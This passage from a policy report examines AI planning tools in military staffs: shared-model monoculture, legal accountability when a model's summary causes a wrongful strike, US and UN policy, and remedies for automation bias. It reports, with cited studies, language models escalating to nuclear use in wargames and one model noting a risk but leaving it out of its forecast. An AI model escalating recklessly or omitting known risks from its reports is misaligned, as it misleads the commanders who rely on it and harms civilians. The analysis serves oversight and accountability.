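These studies also did not give a model's strategic advice to some human teams but not others and compare their decisions. Rivera and colleagues worry that leaders who come to depend on such advice will carry it out with little thought, which would leave the model in charge in practice. The War College students did the opposite. A commander may find it easier to reject an alarming recommendation than to notice a slanted summary.

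### When every staff asks a similar model

Headquarters can catch each other's mistakes only if they make different ones. Suppose each of three headquarters has a 20% chance of missing a threat. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on one model's list of threats, that chance could rise to 20%.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders who share the same systems will lose the variety of thought they need to recognise deception and surprise. They call this "algorithmic monoculture". The worry is plausible, since the US military and NATO both use Maven, but the argument is theoretical.

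Experiments partly support it. Seventeen of the 20 models Chupilkin tested, which came from many companies, gave most weight to the chance of success. None of the three models Payne tested ever made a concession. In the 2026 nuclear benchmark, all eight models almost always advised states against acquiring nuclear weapons, and statistical tests found no significant difference between any two of them on that question.

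However, the same tests found that 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly on how far to escalate in a crisis. Similarity on one subject also did not carry over to others. DeepSeek and GLM, for example, gave the most similar advice on escalation but quite different advice on arms control.

Two staffs that use the same model may also get different answers, since a model's answers often change from one run to the next. This variation offers less protection than it seems to, because all the answers draw on the same training, and a danger that the training text rarely mentions could be missing from every one. Multiple-choice tests can't detect such shared omissions because researchers write the options in advance.

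When opposing sides use the same model, the outcome seems to depend on which model it is. In Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4's game against itself ended in seven turns, with nuclear escalation by the fourth. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This evidence is only suggestive, because each model played itself only once and the scenarios differed. The countries in Rivera's study also shared a model, but there were no mixed games for comparison, so it is unknown whether sharing a model made them escalate.

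Real adversaries may well use models from different countries. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* reports that Chinese and Western models escalated in systematically different ways. In the nuclear benchmark, though, both the most and the least escalatory models were Chinese, so a model's country of origin does not reliably predict its advice.

Peter Layton suggests that if both sides use decision support software, they may drift into a static war of attrition. He thinks such software could conceivably have contributed to the 2023 stalemate in Ukraine, but calls the link "unprovable". Stalemate can also develop without such software, as it did on the Western Front in the First World War.

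### What a model may add

Human staffs also think alike because their officers have attended the same schools, read the same doctrine and followed the same news. That is why the War College's strategists left out Taiwan. A model with different leanings might help staffs find what they overlook, even if it also misses things.

In a small test within the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options and propose something else. The models did so in 40 of 136 responses. On arms control, where the experts had offered only cooperation or refusal, 14 of 24 responses rejected both and proposed cooperating on certain conditions. These responses usefully corrected a list that experts had written and reviewed. But most of the 40 proposals combined or qualified options already on the list, so they are better evidence that models can refine a choice than that they can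 find a new one.

A model can also identify a risk and then leave it out of its forecast. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote in its assessment that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike". It then predicted only a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 went further that same turn. Staff who read only the prediction would have been surprised. The assessment would at least have given them a reason to ask what to do if the next threat was real.

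## Who answers for a plan that an AI helped to write?

People have to answer for a language model's mistakes, because the model can't be court-martialed. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, whatever software the staff used. If an AI planner overlooks a broken crane and tanks come ashore a week late, an inquiry may find that an officer neglected a duty, and the commander may lose the job, but nobody has committed a war crime. The law of war has little bearing on most planning errors like this one. International law matters most when the plan includes an attack.

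### What the law requires of planners and commanders

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties in Article 57. They bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a group that can include staff officers as well as commanders. When Switzerland ratified the treaty, it accepted these duties only for commanders at battalion level and above, but it later withdrew that reservation. The United States has not ratified the treaty, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

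Planners must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians low, and give up any attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If they learn that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

"Feasible" roughly means practically possible in the circumstances, given what people knew or could reasonably have found out at the time. A planner who checks properly and is still wrong has not broken the rule. Software can change what is feasible, though. No officer could search 4,000 reports for every mention of one building before a deadline, but if a tool can do it in minutes, a staff that didn't try is harder to excuse.

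Software can also reduce the time people spend checking. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reports on one such tool and on continuing concern about how to govern software agents. But nobody has to approve options as fast as a machine can produce them, so speed would be a poor excuse for not checking if a headquarters chose to work at that pace.

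These detailed duties apply to attacks, which the treaty defines as acts of violence against the adversary, so they do not cover a convoy's sailing schedule. Other military operations come under a more general duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

Command responsibility covers only commanders' liability for crimes committed by their subordinates. Under Additional Protocol I, a commander is liable for failing to act after learning of a subordinate's breach, or after receiving information that should have revealed it. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses the standard "should have known", which lawyers generally read as stricter.

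Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If an officer passes on a machine's mistake in good faith, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. The doctrine of command responsibility could apply if officers kept using a tool they knew listed civilians as fighters, and the commander received reports of this and did nothing.

Commanders also answer directly for their own orders. But war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Some courts have accepted recklessness, but ordinary carelessness is rarely enough. A commander who approves a target after a careless check may therefore break Article 57 and face discipline without being guilty of a war crime. In either case, the state is responsible for what its armed forces do.

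### From a summary to a signed order

Suppose the convoy has to pass a stretch of coast where the enemy has anti-ship missiles. The staff plans to destroy the missiles first, but a summary introduces an error.

| Stage | What happens | What normally stays on file |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A March report places missiles in a warehouse. A June report mentions families sheltering in "the old cannery", which is the same building. A language model lists the warehouse as a reported missile store, leaves out the date and does not connect the two names. | Both reports and the summary |
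| Check | An intelligence officer compares the entry with the March report and finds that they match. | Perhaps the officer's initials |
| Course of action | The AI planner uses the summary and proposes a strike on the warehouse on day six. | The last version of the draft |
| Rewriting | A plans officer tidies the paragraph and changes "reported missile store" to "missile store". | A document in the officer's name |
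| Briefing | A slide lists six targets. The legal adviser and the commander see no civilians near any of them. | The slide |
| Order | The commander signs, and an air unit receives a time and coordinates. | The signed order |

An inquiry would find an order with a signature and a paragraph written by an officer. It might never learn that a model had dropped the date. It might also blame the software for certainty that the plans officer added.

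The intelligence officer checked the entry, but only against the report that supported it. Nobody looked for evidence that the building had changed its use. Such a search was probably feasible with three weeks left before the ships sailed. The staff as a whole therefore seems to have fallen short of Article 57, though it would be hard to call any one of these people a criminal.

Staffs made errors like this long before they had AI. In May 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. In July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency. Officers had used a flawed method to locate it, the databases meant to protect sensitive buildings did not have the embassy's correct location, and no review caught either mistake. The CIA later dismissed one officer and disciplined six others, and the United States paid China compensation.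 Nobody stood trial, and China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

The Belgrade inquiry could ask officers how they located the building, but an investigator can't rely on a language model's account of how it wrote the summary.

### Does existing law settle the matter?

The simplest position is that the person who signs the order and the staff are responsible for the plan, however much of the draft a machine wrote. On this view, an officer who takes a target from a language model has the same duty to verify it as one who takes it from an old map, and officers can't escape blame by blaming the software.

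Russia made a similar argument about weapons at a UN conference in November 2026, contending that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most of the participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Russia's argument is stronger for planning software, because a person decides before anyone uses force.

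The main objection is that nobody may be guilty even when it is clear under the law who had a duty, as in the warehouse example. Defenders of the existing law can answer, with support from the embassy case, that honest human error has the same result, and that dismissal, discipline and compensation are also forms of accountability.

That answer works better for a single mistake than for a repeated one. A model that often drops dates could cause the same error in 50 target files at several headquarters, with a different officer approving each file. Separate inquiries into the officers could easily miss the common cause. Someone would also have to examine the people who chose the model, tested it and kept it in service.

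### Robots and the responsibility gap

When a robot weapon hits the wrong target, investigators usually have a device, a time, a place and an operator to start from. Philosophers ask whether anyone can fairly be blamed if the machine chose the target itself, a problem they call a "responsibility gap".

Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately attacks soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that nobody could completely predict its behaviour. The commander ordered the mission but did not control the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible, and that using such weapons is unethical because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it.

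Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a less extreme case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the swarm hunts for them one by one. If the swarm's attack then violates the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

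A good reply to Sparrow is that a commander who releases a weapon knowing it is unpredictable has chosen to take that risk, and can answer for the choice even without controlling what the weapon does next. This matters in the dispute over Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. According to Kahn and colleagues, early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and the system's use reflected levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted. If so, an inquiry should look at who set those levels as well as who approved each strike.

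A plan has no effect until someone orders it carried out, so Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise in the same way. The commander's order is easy to identify, but it may be impossible to establish how far the software shaped it.

The two problems can combine when an AI planner assigns an autonomous weapon to a search area and a commander approves the assignment. Investigators may then have to reconstruct how the plan was drafted as well as how the weapon behaved.

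### If people and machines share the decision

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that agency, the capacity to choose and act, is "distributed" between people and machines and arises from the way they interact, so it is misleading to picture a person in charge of a separate tool. The balance of influence between people and machines varies with the arrangement. Bode warns that a person who comes in only at the end may be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without much effect on the decision.

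Bode distinguishes software that describes a situation from software that predicts what will happen and software that recommends what to do. In the warehouse example, the damage began with a description, although recommendations attract the most suspicion. Every course of action the commander then chose among could have relied on the same faulty list of missile sites.

The strongest reply is that a commander can share agency with an AI without sharing responsibility. Commanders have always chosen among options prepared by other people, and a colonel who leaves out an option influences the decision as much as software does. Armed forces handle this by giving each person a duty, not by dividing the blame according to influence. A machine cannot answer for anything, so if they gave it part of the blame, nobody would be accountable for that part.

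Bode's argument can instead widen the search for responsible people. Bode points out that a focus on the final decision draws attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. Designers, data managers and the officials who bought the system made choices that shaped the plan, usually without the theatre commander's involvement, and they can answer for those choices.

#### When the signer takes the blame

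The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over what it did, and that this protects the system and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, and public accounts concentrated on those, although years of relying on automation had given the pilots little practice at this kind of flying.

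One reply is that a commander has far more power than those pilots had, and can refuse to use the software, demand another check or delay the attack. Commanders are also expected to take the blame for things they did not personally do, which gives them a reason to find out how their staffs work.

This answer works well for a general but less well for a major who has to check 300 machine-written entries in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 96 seconds for each. The major did not choose the software, the deadline or the number of entries. Suppliers may also escape liability, because American law makes it hard to sue a contractor whose product met government-approved specifications if the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. So the staff officer is probably the most likely to become a crumple zone.

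### Does Directive 3000.09 cover planning software?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing, clear displays, and technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

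The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so on a plain reading it does not cover an AI planner. It also excludes unarmed platforms, which would include a boat that only searches for mines. Its coverage therefore depends on whether a system is a weapon, not on whether it is a robot or software.

The directive can still affect a machine-written plan indirectly. If the plan uses an autonomous weapon, the people who authorise or direct that use must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive's testing rules apply to the weapon but not to the planning software.

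The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply more broadly, to the department's AI in general, and hold personnel responsible for its use. They call for traceable data and methods but don't specify which drafts or prompts a staff has to keep.

The line between planning and weapons is becoming harder to draw. Just Security notes that it is unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software directing a group of drones can itself be an autonomous weapon if it selects and engages targets without further human intervention. That definition would exclude software that drafts a strike for a commander to approve. Elsewhere, however, the paper would include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could cover almost every planning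 tool in a headquarters.

A definition that broad could be impractical. A program that estimates unloading times can contribute to a death if its estimate delays an escort, but it does not need the same approval as a missile. It would make more sense to set stricter rules for the tasks closest to an attack, such as proposing targets or estimating civilian harm.

The Pentagon may already be changing the directive. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

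The memorandum also orders a separate policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. Because that policy is not restricted to weapons, it may matter more for planning software than the revised directive does.

The memorandum's passage on accountability makes commanders accountable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. It does not establish who answers for a bad campaign plan. CSIS reads the memorandum more broadly, as placing accountability at every level of command.

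Congress has also concentrated on force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. A commander who approves a machine-written target list would seem to satisfy that aim, even if they knew little about where the list came from.

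### The international texts

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, fits planning better because it concerns military AI in general. Kahn and colleagues quote its call for training against automation bias, which covers personnel who "use or approve the use of military AI capabilities". That would include the officer who runs an AI planner and probably the commander who allows its use.

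The declaration is not legally binding, however. Kahn and colleagues, writing in May 2026, gave no count of its endorsements more recent than October 2024. Training also does not settle who is to blame after a failure, although a commander who had completed it would find it harder to claim ignorance of automation bias.

The UN talks deal only with lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have not agreed on what that term covers. Government experts hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, would keep states and individuals responsible at all times under international law. It also calls for testing in realistic conditions and training for the chain of command.

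In May 2025, the draft called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. By December, the wording was "prevent and mitigate". The change may be just a drafting compromise. But detecting the bias requires a record of how people responded to the machine, whereas a government could claim to prevent it by running a training course.

Another omission, of previously agreed language on traceability, predictability and reliability, would matter more to an inquiry. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants in a consultation in early 2026 wanted to restore that language. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later draft dated 5 June 2026.

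In November 2026, the treaty's review conference failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST, the experts will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide its legal form. Even a binding instrument would probably not cover software that only advises a staff.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has treated decision support separately from autonomous weapons. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, it argued that decision-support systems should support human decisions and not replace them, because the legal duties belong to people. After the November conference, it renewed its call for binding rules, but only for autonomous weapons.

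Its position on decision support follows from Article 57. It is hard to show that an officer made the decision and did not merely approve it. In the warehouse example, everyone involved could honestly say that the software had only supported them.

### What records would an inquiry need?

In the warehouse case, the most useful record would link each target to the reports behind it, with their dates. An investigator would then see that the only evidence of missiles was from March, and the commander would see it too if the slide showed the date.

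The June report may never have reached the database, the software may have failed to retrieve it, or the model may have retrieved it and left it out. Different people may be responsible for each failure, such as a data manager, the team that set up the search, or the testers who judged the model fit for summaries. To find out which failure occurred, the headquarters has to save the prompts, the list of documents the software could search, and the list of those it used.

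Successive drafts, with the time and author of each change, would show that the plans officer had removed the word "reported". Without them, a reader of the finished paragraph can't tell whether a person or the machine made the claim stronger. Rejected options are also worth keeping, because they show what else the staff could have chosen.

Investigators also need the exact version of the model, its settings and any standing instructions that the user could not see. They could then give it the same reports 100 times. If it omitted the date in 90 runs, testers should probably have noticed the error, but if it did so in only two, the error would be much harder to foresee. Investigators could also replace "the old cannery" with "the warehouse" in the June report to see whether the different name had caused the failure.

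This works only if the old version still runs. NSPM-11 requires agencies to prevent companies from materially changing an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule should help establish which version a staff was using, but the memorandum does not require anyone to preserve old versions or save prompts.

Rerunning the software shows what it tends to do, but not what the officers would have decided without it. Notes written before they saw its draft would be better evidence of that, although few officers in a hurry will write them for every target.

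To judge what a commander should have known, an inquiry also needs the tool's test results, error reports and warnings, and the dates the headquarters received them. If someone accepted a certain error rate, the file should include the decision and that person's name.

The file should also record the staff's workload. Investigators who see that an officer spent only 40 seconds on the warehouse entry need to know that the officer had 300 entries to check that night. Otherwise, detailed logging could make it easier to blame the person Elish was worried about.

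These records would be valuable to an enemy, and officers who know that every question is recorded may stop asking the awkward ones. A headquarters could save the technical logs automatically, open them only to formal inquiries, and ask officers to write down sources only for the claims on which an attack depends.

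## How should a staff divide the work with an AI?

A headquarters can decide before a crisis which planning work to give to software and which to leave to its officers. Proposals differ most on who should write the courses of action. The brigade staff at Fort Polk wrote them by hand, whereas in the Air Force's experiments software generated them and people chose among them.

### From the first order to the signed plan

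Most people who have tried AI in planning use it first at receipt of mission and in mission analysis. The brigade's three captains, writing for the Modern War Institute, recommend using it heavily in both steps to extract tasks and deadlines and to draft the analysis. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that AI can help, but they want planners to think about a problem before showing it to a model, because a machine's answer can seem authoritative to people who have not yet formed their own.

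A staff can have two officers spend an hour listing the convoy's implied tasks while the software makes its own list. If the officers think of clearing mines and the software finds that the aircraft need permission to cross a neutral country, the combined list is better than either one alone.

During *course of action development*, the captains let AI assist but did not let it write. At this step, a headquarters decides where to concentrate its forces and how much risk to take, and the captains argue that these choices belong to the commander and the officers who know how the commander thinks. In Henley's account of the third DASH sprint, Colonel John Ohlund argues for using software to generate options. Software can work through many combinations of routes, timings and supporting aircraft. Commanders carry out only a few of them, so the others remain available if the situation changes.

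The Air Force has more direct evidence for its rule, since its best tool produced far more viable options than people did, though under conditions that favoured the software. The evidence for the brigade's rule is indirect. Airline pilots who received a complete route tended to adopt it, and a staff might do the same with a complete plan. The brigade also met its deadlines while writing its courses of action by hand, so the rule need not make a staff late. But nobody has compared staffs using each rule on the same problem.

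The two sides were also solving different problems. Finding tankers for a bomber attack means combining known assets within known limits, and an expert can check the result. The choice between one large convoy and several small ones depends on what the commander is willing to lose. A theatre staff could therefore write its two or three concepts by hand and have software work out the ships, escorts and dates for each. The staff could then ask the software for a concept nobody had considered. CADET divided the work similarly more than 20 years ago, when the commander supplied the concept and the program produced the timetable.

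The rule the captains recommend to other brigades is looser than their own practice. It bars AI from writing the commander's intent or the decisive operation (the action meant to accomplish the mission) "without explicit human validation". A hurried staff could read that as permission to let AI write both and have an officer approve them.

During *course of action analysis*, the brigade used AI to critique plans and raise awkward questions. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), goes further, proposing that AI agents wargame plans continuously. During *course of action comparison*, software can safely add up the scores once the commander has decided how much weight each criterion gets.

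None of these proposals lets software approve a plan. For orders production, the captains most valued the tool that turned a spoken explanation of the plan into a draft order. Normally someone takes notes, interprets them and rewrites them in army format, and the commander's meaning can be lost in the process. Software can make the same kind of mistake. If the plans officer says that the second convoy should "probably" wait until the channel is clear, and the draft orders it to wait, the draft leaves out the officer's doubt. But the officer can find this error by comparing the draft with the transcript, which is much easier than judging a plan that the software composed itself.

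### Why did Marine students stop using the tool?

Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, describe five planning exercises that the US Marine Corps' Command and Staff College held in 2024–25. In four of them, the college gave a small number of students a language model tool. Surveys and the vendor's usage records showed that students used it most in the early steps, especially mission analysis. Fewer used it later, but those who did rated its answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu suggest that these students got better results by persisting. The ratings may also have risen because students who had found the tool disappointing were no longer rating it.

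Students also used the tool more outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to consult it when an exercise made him a logistics or information planner, because he expected it to be more reliable on the basics of an unfamiliar field than on the details of his own. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, and those who consulted the tool often found its answers redundant.

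This pattern makes sense, but it is risky because an officer in an unfamiliar job, who has the most to learn from the tool, is also the least able to notice when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled civilian experiments and found that people working with AI did better than either alone mainly on tasks where people were better than the AI. An artillery officer who has to plan the convoy's fuel could use the tool to learn what affects consumption, then ask someone who has fuelled ships to check the figures.

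Students also often asked each other questions instead of using the AI, and many who had been eager to use it became frustrated when they couldn't get useful work from it. Chapa and Cantu conclude that planning teams have to change how they work. They recommend prompt templates written in advance, practice in realistic scenarios, and coaching by a few colleagues who know the tool well. They would also require teams to bring in AI output at set checkpoints, such as mission analysis, course of action comparison and risk assessment.

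Training and templates address the frustration directly. The case for compulsory checkpoints is weaker, because the college did not measure whether students who used the tool wrote better plans. Talking to colleagues may have been the better choice, since it answers the question and also spreads understanding through the staff. A checkpoint is more likely to help if it requires something specific, such as a list of unsourced assumptions. The steps, the size of the staffs, and the students' roles and experience all changed during the year, so the exercises can't show which of these reduced use of the tool.

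### Does it help to answer before seeing the advice?

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in fields such as medicine, finance and recruitment. Six concerned defence, with tasks such as identifying aircraft and managing uncrewed vehicles. None of the six had a staff write a plan, so the review is better evidence about how people check an AI's work than about campaign planning.

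*Cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people think before they accept a machine's answer, are among the best-supported remedies. One version requires users to commit to an answer before they see the advice. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Cognitive forcing reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did, but it took more mental effort, and participants preferred the simple explanations. It helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others.

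The order matters in other tasks too. When Agudo and colleagues had people assess a defendant's guilt, wrong advice from an AI did more damage if people saw it before forming their own judgement. However, Cabitza and colleagues found that radiologists and cardiologists who answered first could become complacent when the AI then agreed with them. A staff and its software might both estimate four days for unloading because they relied on the same old port report, and their agreement would not be evidence that the cranes still work.

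The military evidence for thinking first is mixed. In the small Weasel trial, people who first drafted their own answer still repeated the program's omission. The War College team in the Pacific game started without AI, yet it adopted a flawed plan as soon as it could ask for one. But starting without AI is different from writing down an answer first. In perhaps ten minutes, a staff could write down its preferred port, the number of convoys and the assumptions most likely to fail, then compare these with the AI's draft.

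Romeo and Conti found that explanations are often not enough to prevent automation bias. In several studies, explanations made people trust wrong advice more, because people took the existence of an explanation as a sign of quality. But in maze-solving experiments with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. This suggests that a planning tool should put the date and source beside each unloading time instead of adding a page of argument, so that an officer can check the figure in seconds.

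### Named checkers and awkward questions

The captains want every brigade to name an officer who checks each type of product, and to keep one authoritative version of every document with a record of its changes. They say a brigade that adopts AI without these rules is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it. This is a judgement from experience, because they had no such brigade to compare with their own.

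Naming a checker may do little by itself. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people selected job candidates with help from an AI. Making them responsible for the result had no significant effect on automation bias, but warning them that the system could make errors led them to check more. Romeo and Conti conclude that the evidence doesn't support accountability alone as a remedy, and that designers should make checking easier. So a headquarters that names a major as checker also has to give the major time and a specific task, such as "compare every sailing date with the port's latest report" rather than "validate the annex". Naming one person is still useful because it prevents two officers from each assuming that the other has checked.

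In the same experiment, people looked less closely at the details when the software combined everything about a candidate into one score, though the quality of their decisions did not change significantly. Displaying a single score for each course of action might also discourage officers from examining the details behind it.

Asking AI for questions is safer than asking it for answers, because a bad answer can end up in the order, whereas a bad question only wastes a minute of a meeting. The captains call this the most underappreciated use of AI in their exercise, but they have no measure of how many faults the questions exposed. The questions can also skew the discussion. If the AI's list has 20 questions about submarines and none about mines, the staff may spend the hour on submarines. Officers can reduce that risk by writing down their own worries before they see the list.

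Cabitza and colleagues tested a related idea with 16 orthopaedic specialists looking for fractures in X-rays. The software showed them similar past cases instead of a diagnosis, and Romeo and Conti report that this made the doctors reflect without replacing their judgement. A planning tool could show one past landing that supports the staff's choice of port and another that counts against it. Large landings are much rarer than fractures, though, so the comparisons would be looser.

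### Practising with faulty tools and with none

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to "break" models in training, so that they have seen the tools fail before they depend on them. Nourani and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti review, found that first impressions shape later trust, and they similarly propose showing new users both correct and incorrect output. This fits the finding that people check more when they are warned about errors. But in an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, in which 160 undergraduates managed simulated uncrewed vehicles, feedback meant to calibrate trust did not help them recognise wrong advice. Practice on the particular mistakes a tool makes, such as travel times that ignore a closed road, may therefore be more useful than general advice to be careful.

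Staffs also need to rehearse planning without the tools, or they can't know whether they are able to. In a war, the enemy would try to cut the connection that the Fort Polk tools relied on, and some commercial tools might not be allowed to handle classified data. The captains recommend finding out in advance which tools still work on a poor connection and planning regularly without any of them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also call for a fallback that needs no computers. No trial has measured how much such rehearsals help.

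### Can officers adapt a plan they didn't write?

The US Army relies on *mission command*, in which commanders explain an operation's purpose and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. This works only if people at each level understand the plan well enough to change it sensibly. Wilcox and Metcalf fear that AI will weaken that understanding. They argue that good staff officers "own" a problem because they will have to brief the plan and live with the consequences. Handing the thinking to software, they argue, erodes both ownership and judgement.

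Suppose a staff compared three ports by hand and rejected the western one because its berths were too shallow for the largest ships. When the eastern port closes, the officers remember this and send the smaller ships west. A staff that was given a machine-written plan for the eastern port may have to start again, or ask the software for a new plan that the officers understand no better than the old one. Even Jensen and Strohmeyer, who want much smaller staffs that use AI agents, cite the old saying that plans are worthless but planning is priceless, and accept that agents put the value of planning at risk.

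Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue, on theoretical grounds, that if software makes majors' judgements for them, the army may have less capable generals 15 years later. In their view, officers develop *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation, by repeatedly making their own judgements. They suggest "narrative audits", in which commanders set out the reasoning behind their decisions, and exercises in which colleagues challenge that reasoning.

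There is little direct evidence either way. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with software agents or robots and found that researchers had paid far less attention to how such teams develop over the long term than to how they divide and coordinate tasks. Romeo and Conti mention loss of professional skill only as a risk for future research to address. The crash of Air France Flight 447 showed the danger of people suddenly having to take over a task they rarely practise, but flying by hand is a different skill from planning, and a staff usually has more than a few minutes to recover.

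The usual reply is that AI gives officers more time for judgement, which the captains call "cognitive time". Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in the third DASH sprint, said that AI could free time for "the human aspects of warfare". Instructors at the Army's Command and General Staff College make a similar claim in Small Wars Journal's *Enabling Decision Dominance through Human-Machine Teaming* (2025). None of them measured what people did with the time saved.

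The reply is convincing for some tasks but not others. Hardly anyone learns about a campaign by correcting the same date in four matrices. Reading the higher headquarters' order line by line is also tedious, but an officer who does it learns what the operation is for. It may be better to ask whether a task teaches an officer something they would need to know if the plan failed than to ask, as the captains do, how clerical it is. By that test, software can format the timetable, but at least one officer should read the whole order.

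The Command and General Staff College teaches planning methods before it teaches students to speed them up with AI. Over the year, students first discuss possible uses of AI, then apply simple AI skills to particular planning steps, and then build their own tools, including one for maritime planning factors. Hochfellner also argues that military education must change as AI becomes able to imitate parts of operational planning. Teaching the basics first is sensible, because students who have never estimated an unloading time have no basis for doubting an AI's estimate. But the college has not published a comparison with students who learned planning and AI together.

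Wilcox and Metcalf propose that officers on staffs already at work stop using AI if they notice it eroding their grasp of the plan, and not resume until they understand the plan again. But officers who have lost their grasp may not notice. A commander can check by asking the plans officer, without slides, a question such as what the convoy should do if the port closes on day four.

### Three designs for a smaller staff

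Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that today's system of staff sections, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too large and slow for a war with China, and they propose three replacements.

The *Networked Staff* keeps the familiar sections but with fewer people, and each section works with its own AI agent. The intelligence section's agent would send its estimate of where submarines are waiting straight to the agent that assigns escorts, while officers in both sections reviewed the results. In the *Relational Staff*, teams of agents write competing plans, and the commander or a few senior officers choose between them. One team might plan a single convoy and another several small ones. In the *Adaptive Staff*, a small group of officers develops a plan with a planning agent, and other agents keep adjusting it as they receive news of fuel, losses and the enemy.

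To compare the designs, Jensen and Strohmeyer gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same prompts and asked them to score how each staff would perform against three Chinese campaigns. The models could draw on more than 200 texts about staff organisation, American and Chinese doctrine, and the sociologists whose theories inspired the designs. Each design received 90 scores in all. The averages were:

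| Design | Blockade | Long-range strikes | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 |

The report's main finding is that the Adaptive Staff scored highest in all scenarios, but the Relational Staff scored higher in the landing scenario. The report also gives the Adaptive Staff an overall average of 4.39, but the average of its three scenario scores is 4.23. The differences between designs were statistically significant, but this shows only that the models rated the descriptions differently. Nobody organised a staff in any of these ways and had it plan an operation, and 90 answers from three models are much weaker evidence than 90 exercises would be.

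The scores don't cover traditional staffs, so they can't support the report's claim that smaller staffs generated more viable options faster than larger, traditional ones. Three workshops, each with about ten experienced officers, discussed the results, but the officers were reacting to what the models had already written. The models' answers could have anchored these officers, just as they could anchor a planning team.

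The sponsors and authors also have a stake in the subject. According to the CSIS summary, Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supported the work. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose Donovan platform the study used. These ties don't make the designs bad, and the report calls its results illustrative and recommends several years of wargames to compare the designs.

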